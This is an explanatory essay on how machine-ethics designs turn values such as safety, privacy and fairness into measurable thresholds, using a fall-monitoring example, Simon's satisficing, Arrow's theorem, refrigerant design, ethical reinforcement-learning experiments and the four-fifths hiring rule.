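# Turning values into measurable thresholds in machine ethics, and fixing the levels

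## What it means to give a value a threshold

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy, and surveys 48 such machines. Some follow written rules, some add up good and bad consequences, and some learn from human verdicts on cases. One family of designs gives each value, such as safety or privacy, a score and a level that counts as good enough. The machine chooses among the options that reach those levels.

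A monitoring system in the home of an older man who lives alone and has fallen twice picks one of four settings each night. Two values bear on the choice, his safety and his privacy. A value is anything people hold to matter morally in a decision. Neither value comes as a number, so the designers pick a measure for each, a quantity that stands for the value. For safety, they use the share of falls that the system notices within ten minutes. For privacy, they use the minutes of identifiable video it records in a night. They then set a threshold on each measure, the level that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The system must notice at least 90% of falls within ten minutes and record at most 60 minutes of identifiable video a night. The figures are made up, but the steps are the usual ones.

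| Setting | Falls noticed within ten minutes | Identifiable video per night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion sensors only | 72% | none |
| Triggered camera (switches on when the sensors report unusual stillness) | 91% | 20 minutes on average |
| Timed camera (on for a fixed period around bedtime and waking) | 94% | 50 minutes |
| All-night camera | 99% | 480 minutes |

The sensors alone miss too many falls, and the all-night camera records too much video. The triggered camera and the timed camera both meet the thresholds, and a system that accepts either without comparing them is satisficing. Designers who want a single answer can add a tie-break, such as the least video. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a similar combination of thresholds and optimization in machine learning, where engineers may train a classifier for the highest accuracy while setting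 thresholds for its false positive rate, coverage and running time.

A weighted sum instead multiplies each measure in the table by a weight and adds the results. If each percentage point of falls noticed adds one point and each minute of video subtracts a hundredth of a point, the all-night camera scores 94.2 and the timed camera 93.5. The all-night camera wins because its five extra percentage points of falls noticed outweigh more than seven extra hours of video, a trade-off the thresholds rule out.

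It matters that the levels appear in the program. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the implicit kind with a cash machine, which handles money honestly because its programmers made it accurate, although nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and works out what to do from them. The monitoring system is explicit in this sense, if only barely, because its program contains the number 60, which someone can find and dispute.

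### Simon's aspiration levels

The idea of accepting whatever is good enough comes from economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the standard picture of a chooser who can list every outcome, put a value on each and compute the best option. He saw no evidence that people make, or could make, such computations when facing a choice of any complexity.

Simon's replacement starts by reducing the value of an outcome to two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might count any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Psychologists already called this boundary the aspiration level. Simon gave two replies to the objection that a sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. The first was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must take or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether $25,000 will come. The second was that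 two grades can be a fair approximation where extra money matters less and less as the price rises. This second reply applies less easily to the monitoring system. A 60-minute limit treats no video and 59 minutes of video as equally private, which is reasonable only if differences below the limit matter little to the man on camera.

Simon then extended the idea to a person with several values that lack a common denominator, such as someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. Write V_i(s) for how well outcome s does on value i, and k_i for the level set on that value. The outcome is satisfactory when

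V_i(s) ≥ k_i for every i,

and the person looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Nothing in the rule requires the values to be commensurable, that is, to have gains and losses that one can compare on a common scale. The job-seeker never has to work out how much salary a mild winter is worth.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reports that Simon did not name this procedure in 1955 and introduced the word "satisficing" in a follow-up article a year later. It reduces his basic model to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and, if none does within a fixed period, adjust the level and search again.

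A moral threshold differs from a house price in the last step. Simon pointed out that his rule does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that there is only one. If the search finds none, he said, the level can fall or the chooser can look for options beyond those considered so far. A seller who lowers the price loses only money, but a monitoring system that lowered its safety level whenever no setting reached it would not really have a safety level. Its designers can keep the comparison with levels and leave out the automatic lowering, but then they have to decide what the system does when no setting passes.

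### What the numbers allow

A threshold has to be set on a number, and some numbers support more arithmetic than others. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), sorts scales by the operations that produce them. It describes three types, apart from numbers that serve only as labels, like those on football shirts.

An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratches which, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Medians and percentiles make sense on such a scale, but strictly speaking, averages do not. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. One can subtract and average Celsius temperatures, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale,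 such as duration in seconds, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" means something. Counts and probabilities are stricter still, because their unit is fixed too.

Both measures in the monitoring example are at the strong end of this list. Suppose instead that the designers had asked three residents to rate how intrusive each setting felt, from 1 to 5. One setting gets 3, 3 and 3, and another gets 1, 2 and 5. The averages are 3 and about 2.7, so the setting with mixed ratings looks less intrusive. But if the ratings show only order, the top grade could just as well be numbered 9. The averages would then be 3 and 4, and the setting with mixed ratings would look more intrusive. The medians, 3 and 2, keep the same order under either numbering.

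Stevens did not want to outlaw averages of ordinal data, since they often lead to useful results. He warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians reject the whole approach. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who use the typology to guide the design of statistical software ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of later work on data analysis. The scale type also depends on the measuring procedure, not on the thing measured. The scratch test puts hardness on an ordinal scale, while other tests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, allow a ratio scale. Designers who have only ordinal ratings of privacy may just need a better measuring procedure.

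For a plain threshold on a single score, though, order is enough. Renumbering the grades and the threshold together, in any way that preserves their order, does not change which options pass. Order is no longer enough when a design subtracts scores or adds them up.

### Decisions that follow one another

Many machines choose repeatedly, and each choice affects what they face next. If the monitoring system films too much, the man may unplug the camera, making every later night less safe. The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, which are the situations the machine can be in; actions, which are what it can do in them; the probability of each next state, given the present state and action; and rewards, which are numbers for how well each step serves the task. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend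 only on the present state and action, not on how the machine got there. A policy is a rule that tells the machine what to do in every state it may reach. The expected total of a policy is the sum of its rewards, averaged over everything that might happen and weighted by probability. Later rewards often count for somewhat less.

Simon's house sale is a small example. The state is the day and the offer on the table, the actions are to accept or to wait, and the reward is the price. Suppose the sale lasts three days and a dealer will certainly pay $12,000 on the last day. On each earlier day one offer arrives, equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000. The seller can solve this by working backwards. On day two the seller should take anything above $12,000, so a seller who reaches day two can expect the average of $12,000, $14,000 and $18,000, about $14,667. On day one the seller should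 therefore accept only $18,000. The policy is a list of acceptance prices, one for each day, and its expected price is about $15,778. Simon proved the general rule in an appendix, which is that the right acceptance price today equals what the seller can expect from waiting and choosing well afterwards. He added that the calculation requires almost complete knowledge of future offers, and that real sellers start high and adjust.

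These acceptance prices are thresholds derived from the goal of getting as much money as possible. A limit of 60 minutes of video can't be derived in this way unless someone first decides how many minutes of privacy noticing a fall is worth. Using thresholds let the designers skip that comparison.

### Four things a threshold can apply to

"At most 60 minutes of video" is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the limit applies to. Simon (1953), in a RAND Corporation draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, gave three versions of the good-enough rule. The level can apply to every possible outcome of an act, to the average outcome, or to the chance of an outcome that falls short. Machine ethics designs use rules similar to all three, along with thresholds on the difference between two acts.

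In the simplest case, a threshold applies to the score of a single act, but someone still has to specify which score. Suppose that in each of the night's eight hours there is an independent one-in-ten chance that the sensors report unusual stillness, and that the triggered camera then records for 25 minutes. It records an average of 8 × 0.1 × 25 = 20 minutes per night, the figure in the table, but 200 minutes on the worst possible night. Under Simon's strict rule, which requires every possible outcome to meet the level, the triggered camera fails and the timed camera, which always records 50 minutes, passes.

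A threshold can also apply to the difference between two acts. The designers might allow a more intrusive setting only if it raises the share of falls noticed by at least 15 percentage points. Whether the timed camera is acceptable then depends on the alternative, because it gains 22 points over sensors alone but only 3 over the triggered camera. Frameworks built on moral duties use the term "duty differential" for how much more one action satisfies a duty than another does. Measuring differences requires at least an interval scale. If small differences are ignored, two options can each match a third without matching each other, an awkward property that Artinger and colleagues trace to a 1956 paper by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce on differences too small to notice. For example, if gaps under 35 minutes count as no difference in privacy, then sensors alone (0 minutes) match the triggered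 camera (20), and the triggered camera matches the timed one (50), yet sensors alone count as more private than the timed camera.

Over a longer course of action, the threshold can apply to the expected total. A limit of 60 minutes a night becomes 1,800 minutes over a 30-night month. A policy that runs the all-night camera on three nights and the sensors alone on the other 27 records 1,440 minutes, which is within the monthly limit, although the nightly limit would have ruled out all three camera nights. The designers may want this if the man is ill for three nights, but it may also be a loophole. Using totals also requires a scale with equal intervals. If courses of action differ in length, the scale needs a true zero as well, because adding a constant to every step's score would change the totals of long courses more than those of short ones.

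Finally, a threshold can apply to the probability of a violation. The triggered camera exceeds the 60-minute limit whenever the sensors report stillness in three or more of the eight hours, which happens on about 3.8% of nights. The timed camera never exceeds it. If the designers tolerate at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, they must reject the triggered camera, even though it records less than half as much video on average. A probability threshold does not depend on how far a night exceeds the limit, so 75 minutes and 200 minutes each count as one violation. But it needs only an ordinal scale, because it uses only whether the score exceeded the limit.

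### What the designers still have to settle

This leaves open what to measure, who fixes the level, and how much the decision depends on that level. Zhong and colleagues list questions similar to the last two among the field's open problems, asking who should decide what counts as ethical and how anyone can check that a machine behaves as well as expected.

Minutes of identifiable video may be a poor measure of privacy if the man is bothered by who watches the recordings. He might also set the limit at ten minutes, while his daughter would give up any amount of privacy to have 99% of falls noticed, and the company that sells the system has its own reasons to prefer one number to another. If the 60-minute limit stays fixed and ties go to the option with the least video, the system's choice depends on the safety threshold. It uses the sensors alone up to 72%, the triggered camera above 72%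 and up to 91%, and the timed camera above 91% and up to 94%. Above 94% the thresholds are infeasible, meaning that no available option meets them all. The levels at which the chosen option changes are called flip points, and designers who chose 90% because it is a round number are one percentage point below the flip point at 91%.

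## Deciding whether a value should have a threshold

Designers who don't want a decision to depend on a round number can avoid thresholds. They can assign monetary values to falls and video, as in cost-benefit analysis, or weigh one directly against the other. They can choose the setting whose worst feature is least bad (the maximin rule). They can also reconsider what safety and privacy are for and check whether the two really conflict. Ranking the settings on each value and combining the rankings would be simpler still, but Arrow's theorem about voting limits how well this can work.

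### Arrow's theorem applied to values

Suppose the designers are choosing between a camera, floor sensors and an alarm pendant, and that safety, privacy and low cost all matter. The camera is safest, then the floor sensors, then the pendant, which people forget to wear. The floor sensors are most private, then the pendant, then the camera. The pendant is cheapest, then the camera, then the floor sensors. The camera beats the floor sensors on two of the three values, the floor sensors beat the pendant on two, and the pendant beats the camera on two. The designers can't choose by following the majority of values, because each option loses to another.

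In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some defect. He had voters in mind, but the proof works equally well with values in their place. Given at least two values and three options, no method that uses only the rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The overall order covers all the options and contains no circles.
- The method works whatever the individual rankings happen to be.
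- If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall order (the Pareto condition).
- The order of two options depends only on how the values rank those two, not on a third option.
- No single value dictates the overall order.

Majority voting fails the first condition. Awarding points for each place in the rankings fails the fourth, because adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

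A very similar impossibility holds even if designers want only the best option, as they usually do, rather than a complete order. Counting safety twice because it matters more doesn't avoid the problem, and neither does replacing ranks with interval scales, as long as each value keeps its own unit. The theorem rules out a general method but still allows for easy cases, such as a device that comes first on all three values.

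*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) discusses the same obstacle in combining people's preferences about AI systems. According to the paper, a common workaround is to consider only the Pareto front, the set of options where improving on one value means doing worse on another. All four settings in the home monitoring example are on that front, since noticing more falls requires more video, so this workaround would not help the designers choose between them.

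### What each method needs

To get further, designers have to bring in more information than the rankings contain, or ask for less than a complete order.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-benefit analysis | A price in money for every gain and loss | Prices for things like privacy depend on how one asks |
| Weighted sum | Equal steps on each measure and a rate of exchange between them | A large enough gain elsewhere makes up for any loss |
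| Maximin | A way to tell whether one value's level is worse than another's | A tiny loss on the weakest value outweighs any gain |
| Thresholds | A level on each measure | Several options may pass, or none |
| Renewed judgment | Arguments about what the values are for | It may water a value down, or fail to end the conflict |

Cost-benefit analysis uses money as its common scale, but prices are hard to determine. In surveys, people say they would pay less to keep a piece of nature than they would want as compensation for losing it. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, Dutch planners proposed closing off the Eastern Scheldt, an estuary in the southwest. Their cost-benefit analysis treated safety as something money could not measure and left ecology out, so it was no use when the two came into conflict over the plan. A group of students first worked out the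 new option that eased this conflict, a barrier that stays open to the tide and closes when a flood threatens.

A weighted sum needs only a rate of exchange between values, not prices. For example, it needs to specify how many minutes of video are worth a one-percentage-point increase in the share of falls noticed. This rate can vary, because going from 50% to 51% may matter more than going from 98% to 99%. But changing the weights can cause problems. *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers machines that average the verdicts of several ethical theories, weighting the more credible ones more heavily. If those weights change with context, the average can fail to prefer an option that every theory prefers.

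Maximin needs only a ranking of levels, but the ranking has to compare levels of different values. The designers would have to judge whether the triggered camera's level of safety is worse than the timed camera's level of privacy. If they could do this and graded every level from 0 to 10, a setting with 4 for safety and 5 for privacy would rank above one with 3.9 for safety and 9 for privacy.

Thresholds avoid comparisons across values by giving up a complete ranking of the options. If two options pass and one is better on every value, the thresholds alone give no reason to prefer it, which is an argument for adding a tie-break.

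### Choosing a refrigerant

The search for a new refrigerator coolant started with thresholds and returned to judgment later. Household refrigerators used CFC 12 until governments moved to ban CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Van de Poel (2001) reconstructs the search in *Investigating Ethical Issues in Engineering Design* from engineering journals, conference proceedings and interviews. The replacement had to work well in a compressor, be cheap and nonflammable, have little or no toxicity, and do little harm to the ozone layer and the climate.

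*Quest for Alternatives* (McLinden and Didion, 1987) arranges the candidate refrigerants in a triangle, with methane or ethane at the top. Each row down replaces one hydrogen atom with chlorine (toward the left) or fluorine (toward the right). Molecules with more hydrogen break down sooner in the atmosphere but also burn more easily, so the conflict between safety and the environment comes from the chemistry. *Search for Alternative Refrigerants* (McLinden and Didion, 1988) reports that the trade-offs vary systematically with molecular structure.

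The two engineers left one area of the triangle blank for substances acceptable in all three respects, which amounted to setting three thresholds. For toxicity and flammability, they could rely on the classes in the American refrigeration industry's safety code. For atmospheric lifetime, the threshold was at least one hydrogen atom. CFC 12 failed because it has no hydrogen. Propane and isobutane have plenty of hydrogen but failed because they are highly flammable. Of the main candidates for household refrigerators, only HFC 134a passed all three tests, and the industry preferred it.

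Environmental groups objected that one hydrogen atom was too lenient a level, because HFC 134a warms the climate much more than the flammable coolants do. Greenpeace persuaded a former East German manufacturer to build a refrigerator with a flammable coolant, and the German certification body TÜV approved it as safe. Other German and then European manufacturers followed. Safety mattered no less to them, but they now judged it by whether the whole refrigerator was likely to explode rather than by whether the coolant could burn, and a refrigerator with a little isobutane in it can pass that test. This renewed judgment let in an option that the first set of thresholds had excluded.

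Better numbers on the old measures would probably not have produced the same result. McLinden, Brown and colleagues later screened a comprehensive chemical database for substances with little effect on the climate (*Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*). Only a few pure fluids had the right combination of properties, and all of them were at least slightly flammable. Designers who kept "no flammability" and tightened the climate threshold to that level would find that no suitable pure fluid met both.

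### Obligations and near misses

One argument for thresholds is that they need no common scale. Another is that some things should not be traded for gains elsewhere. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that refusing to trade friendship for money is part of what friendship is, so someone who names a price for betraying a friend has misunderstood the relationship. Psychologists call such exchanges taboo trade-offs. One explanation of the taboo is that values like friendship come with an obligation to respect them to at least some minimum degree. A threshold can express that minimum directly, but a weighted sum cannot, because a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh the betrayal at any finite weight.

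A skeptic can answer that every choice implies an exchange rate between values. *Ethics2vec* (2025) takes roughly this approach, using a weighted sum to infer an automatic system's hidden values from its decisions. In the monitoring example, the thresholds and the tie-break selected the triggered camera. A weighted sum picks the same camera if it treats a minute of video as being as bad as a drop of between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points in falls noticed, so perhaps the thresholds only hid the exchange rate. But if other settings were available, the same thresholds would imply a different rate. That inconsistency is a fault only if safety and privacy really share a scale, because otherwise there is no rate to keep consistent.

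The near-miss objection is harder to answer. Suppose a new radar sensor records no video and detects 89.9% of falls. The 90% threshold rules it out in favor of a camera, however cheap, comfortable or private the radar is. No family would care about a tenth of a percentage point, and telling 89.9% from 90% with any confidence would take hundreds of thousands of recorded falls.

Allowing ordinary trade-offs above the floor, as defenders of thresholds can propose, doesn't by itself make the radar acceptable, because the radar is still below the floor. It also makes the jump at the floor more conspicuous. Suppose that above 90% the designers count one percentage point as worth ten minutes of video, so a tenth of a point is worth one minute. If the only alternative to the radar is a camera that notices exactly 90% and records 50 minutes, the designers must choose the camera under this rule. A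 tenth of a point is then worth more than 50 minutes just below the floor and one minute just above it.

The reply is stronger if the designers use it to justify moving the threshold. If trade-offs cover what is merely desirable, the threshold only has to mark what the man is owed, which might be 80%. The radar then passes, and it beats the triggered camera, whose extra 1.1 points are worth 11 minutes but require giving up 20. A design could still be rejected for reaching only 79.9%, and obligations seldom have such exact limits. But if the designers have good grounds for the number, the rejection is at least based on something the man could claim he is owed. Whether they do is discussed later.

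### Options on a par

Several options may remain above the floor, and it isn't obvious that one of them must be best. Suppose one nuclear reactor design scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and another scores 3 and 9. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, the first design wins. But if both designs are acceptable, a committee may be unable to call either one better.

A well-known argument holds that the two reactors are not equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But making the first reactor slightly cheaper to run would probably not settle the committee's choice, so the two were not equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that such options stand in a fourth relation, parity, distinct from better, worse and equal. Each is better in some respects, they differ greatly in kind, and neither is better overall. More research would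 not help, because even the full set of reasons does not favor either option. In her view, the people choosing must commit to one, as someone does in accepting or refusing an offer of marriage, and the commitment gives them a new reason.

Philosophers dispute whether parity exists. The committee's trouble might instead come from ignorance, or from the vagueness of "better overall". But even the possibility of parity is a problem for weighted sums, which can only rank one option above the other or rate the two exactly equal. In the monitoring example, the all-night camera scored 94.2 and the timed camera 93.5, and the designers can't tell from those figures whether the difference matters. Thresholds are easier to reconcile with parity because they don't rank the acceptable options. However, they don't settle who should commit to one of those options. Plausibly, it should be whoever has to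 live with the result, in which case the man, rather than a tie-break in the software, should choose between the triggered and the timed camera.

### What weights cannot select

Some options never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. A fifth setting for the monitoring system, for example, might detect 92% of falls and record 45 minutes of video. It would beat the triggered camera (91%, 20 minutes) only if each minute of video counted for less than 0.04 percentage points of detection, and the timed camera (94%, 50 minutes) only if each minute counted for more than 0.4. No weight meets both conditions, so no weighted sum of these two measures would select this setting. But it would be the only one to meet thresholds of at least 92% detection and at most 45 minutes of video.

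This may be no loss, because alternating the triggered and timed cameras from night to night averages 92.5% and 35 minutes, which is better than the fifth setting on both measures. The fifth setting is worth having only if each night has to meet the levels.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares three ways of discouraging violations. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, to train agents for a survival game called Craftax. In one task, killing a harmless animal raised the agent's score but counted as a violation. One agent was trained on a weighted sum of score and violations, and another with a limit on average violations per game. A third received credit for its score only while the current game stayed within one violation. The methods were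 indistinguishable by average score and average violations. But over about 2,400 games each, the third agent exceeded one violation in 0.4% of games, the agent with the average limit in 1.3%, and the weighted-sum agent in 13.8%.

The last figure somewhat overstates the threshold's advantage. The weighted agent also had a slightly higher score (35.3 against 34.2) and killed more often overall. With a heavier weight, it scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 kills in the worst tenth of its games, close to the threshold agent's 1.04. The threshold's advantage over the average limit was larger in a second task, about cutting too much wood. The threshold agent had more than one violation in 10% of games, compared with 55% for the agent with the average limit, although one training run in that task failed. Singh and colleagues consider an average limit sufficient where good episodes can make up for bad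 ones, as with a power budget.

### Finding the right weight

A designer also has to choose the weights. In the monitoring example, the all-night camera scored highest because each minute of video deducted 0.01 points. With a deduction between about 0.012 and 0.1 points per minute, the timed camera would have scored highest. A weighted sum, too, has points where a small change in a weight changes the choice, and a designer can be just as close to one without noticing.

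Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, offer a way to calculate the weight. They give the agent one reward for its own task and another for ethical behavior, then add the two, weighting the ethical reward heavily enough that an agent that maximizes the sum always puts ethics first. The weight is calculated to ensure this strict priority, not to reflect anyone's opinion about how much ethics is worth.

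In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) applied the method to a small simulated world where an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The agent might push someone off the bridge, and other people might fall into the water and drown unless it pulls them out. The algorithm returned an ethical weight of 0.53 when it counted only the usual starting position, and 3.56 when it counted every state the agent might be in. The higher number came from a state in which the agent is about to deliver the package and has to turn back for a rescue.

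A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why the position matters so much. Let a delivery and a rescue each earn one point, let the rescue's point count w times, and let every step of delay shrink a reward by a tenth. Delivery ends the episode, so an agent that delivers first loses the chance of a rescue. If the rescue takes 3 steps and postpones delivery from step 10 to step 14, it pays when

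w × 0.9³ > 0.9¹⁰ − 0.9¹⁴,

that is, when w is above about 0.16. If the agent is one step from delivery, the rescue takes 10 steps and delivery slips to step 20, it pays when

w × 0.9¹⁰ > 0.9 − 0.9²⁰,

which requires w above about 2.23. The moral importance of the rescue is the same in both cases. Only the size of the temptation has changed.

Dargasz trained the weighted agent at 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum, and compared it with an agent she designed to reason from explicit duties. A simulated judge had taught the duty-based agent not to push people off the bridge, to rescue people from the water, and to put rescue first when the two conflict. The duty-based agent also had a threshold. A separate network blocked any action whose estimated risk of pushing someone exceeded 0.8, unless a rescue took priority. Each agent went through 1,000 test episodes.

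| | Duty-based agent | Weighted agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes in which someone fell or was pushed into the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The 44 pushes match the 44 episodes in which the duty-based agent detected a conflict between its duties. It ranked rescue first, so it ignored the person on the bridge. The weighted agent had learned that there was time to spare. It waited one step for that person to move, because the penalty for waiting was very small and the penalty for pushing was a full point, and it still reached the swimmer in time. The judge who taught the duty-based agent its priorities was assumed not to know how long a person could stay afloat, so the ranking was reasonable when the judge made it.

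The gap in rescues means less than it seems to, because neither agent left anyone to drown. The weighted agent learned where people fell in and waited there, while the duty-based agent often made its delivery, which ended the episode, before anyone had fallen.

The weighted agent's success depended on the layout. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the required weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2, and the weighted agent trained on the old layout made only 61 rescues in 791 episodes with someone in the water. The duty-based agent also did badly, with 99 rescues in 396 such episodes. It recovered after Dargasz retrained one of its networks, while the weighted agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the search for a weight ran past its two-hour limit.

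Strict ranking had trouble with probabilities because the duty-based agent's priorities took no account of them. In one version, a collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time and a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. Dargasz started the agent 1,000 times from a state in which its duties conflicted, and it pushed 456 people off the bridge and made 761 rescues. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it pushed almost as many people, 450, but made only 413 rescues.

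Both agents put any rescue before any delivery, and a last layout shows the drawback. In it, a person in the water could not get out but was in no danger of drowning. The agent could take the shortest path to them, or a slightly longer one that passed the delivery point. Both agents took the shortest path, although Dargasz thinks the detour was probably permissible. A threshold on waiting time could have allowed the detour, but someone would have had to decide how long a person can reasonably wait in the water.

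## Choosing a measure for each value

Designers who limit waiting time assume that seconds in the water are the right thing to count. They could instead count rescues or estimate the swimmer's chance of drowning, and the agent would behave differently under each measure. Most values can be measured in more than one way, and designers have to choose a measure before they can set a level.

### From value to requirement

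Van de Poel's value hierarchy, a diagram he proposed in 2013, breaks the choice of a measure into steps. The value is at the top. The middle level contains norms, which are things people should do or avoid if they take the value seriously. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough to check. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues illustrate the steps with an app for people with chronic lung disease. The value is well-being, one norm is to make flare-ups less likely, and the matching requirement is that the app calculates the probability of a flare-up and recommends what to do about it.

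Someone can accept the value these steps start from and still reject the threshold they end with, so the steps are not deductions. Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions chicken farming as one of van de Poel's examples. EU law requires at least 750 square centimeters of cage for each hen, but someone can care about the welfare of hens and still think the figure should be 1,000, or that hens shouldn't live in cages. Getting from "welfare" to "750" takes both facts about hens and a judgment about how much space is enough.

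IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide for designers, describes each step as a translation. Its example translates users' autonomy into the norm of not steering their decisions, and that norm into requirements such as always showing the available options. Van de Poel tests the first step by asking whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are enough. The same test is useful for the step from norms to requirements, because a system can meet the requirement to always show every option and still steer people by putting the one its maker prefers at the top.

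The hierarchy also treats each value separately. In the lung app, a low threshold for "contact your doctor" protects patients but sends more of them to overworked clinics, and a high one does the reverse. Ziegfeld and colleagues object that value hierarchies often don't show how values affect one another over time, and give little practical guidance on filling them in.

### The four-fifths rule

Fairness in hiring has gone through all these steps in the United States. Suppose an employer uses software to screen job applicants. One norm under fairness is to avoid a screen that rejects one group much more often than another, unless the screen tests something the job requires. To turn "much more often" into a requirement, one needs a number. Let a group's selection rate be the share of its applicants who are selected. Then

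impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (highest selection rate of any group).

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". The cases below are invented.

| Case | Men selected | Women selected | Women's ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical employer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Few applicants | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 |
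| Many applicants | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,100 of 10,000 (41%) | 0.82 |
| Easy test | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 0.97 |

The first employer fails but would pass if it selected 24 women. The second also fails, but selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The third passes, although a gap of nine percentage points among 20,000 people is far too large to be due to chance. The fourth passes easily, although women fail its test two and a half times as often as men. Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates would have revealed that gap, and the idea of fairness gives no reason to prefer one comparison over the other.

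A California advisory committee on testing proposed the 80% figure in the early 1970s, reportedly as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies allowed exceptions for small samples and for smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant. They soon explained that the figure was a rule of thumb for spotting serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

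Critics complain that people treat it as the legal test anyway. The actual test is in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out its three steps. The person complaining must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, which means it falls more heavily on one group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The impact ratio bears only on the first step, so an employer can lawfully use a screen with a ratio of 0.6 if it tests for something the job requires. Even a ratio of 0.85 doesn't guarantee that a screen is lawful,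 since the gap may be real and the test useless.

The same opinion, from June 2026, concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. It interprets Title VII as guaranteeing equal treatment, not equal outcomes, so unequal selection rates matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose. This disagreement is about the norm, and moving the level from 0.8 to 0.7 would not settle it, because a designer who followed the opinion would keep race and sex out of the decision and might not set a ratio at all.

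The Guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared, but agencies have been dropping them since. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules on July 31. In *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, NT Lakis expects this change to have limited practical impact on private employers. HR Daily Advisor reported that the Labor Department repealed the regulations containing its copy, effective October 26. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, projected a final repeal of its own version in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. No final rule had appeared when the National Law Review reported this plan. Rejected applicants can still sue under Title VII, which never contained the ratio.

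### Where the scores come from

Selection rates come from counting people. Privacy, autonomy and transparency are harder to count, and designers get scores for them in three main ways.

Designers can assign the scores themselves. In some duty-based systems, they use small integers to rate how far an action satisfies or violates each duty. Anyone can read and dispute these scores, and a zero clearly means that the action does neither. But a program that adds or subtracts the scores treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, and the designers have usually just decided that the steps are equal.

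A model can also learn the scores from people's comparisons. In the method of Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, each person says which of two options better serves a given value, or that they are equal. The model looks for a score A for each option that reproduces these answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that option e beats option f is

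P(e beats f) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(f)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these percentages unchanged, so the scale has no true zero. A requirement like "a privacy score of at least 2" therefore means nothing until the designers tie it to something familiar, such as by requiring a setting to be at least as private as the triggered camera in the home monitoring example.

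The size of a gap is also easy to misread, because it reflects how consistently people answer, not how much the difference matters to them. Nearly everyone would agree that 20 minutes of video is more private than 21, so the formula would put the two far apart. If people split evenly over whether a daughter or a company should watch the recordings, those options would get about the same score, however strongly people felt. If everyone agreed about every pair, the comparisons would show only the order of the options, because moving the scores further apart would always improve the formula's fit.

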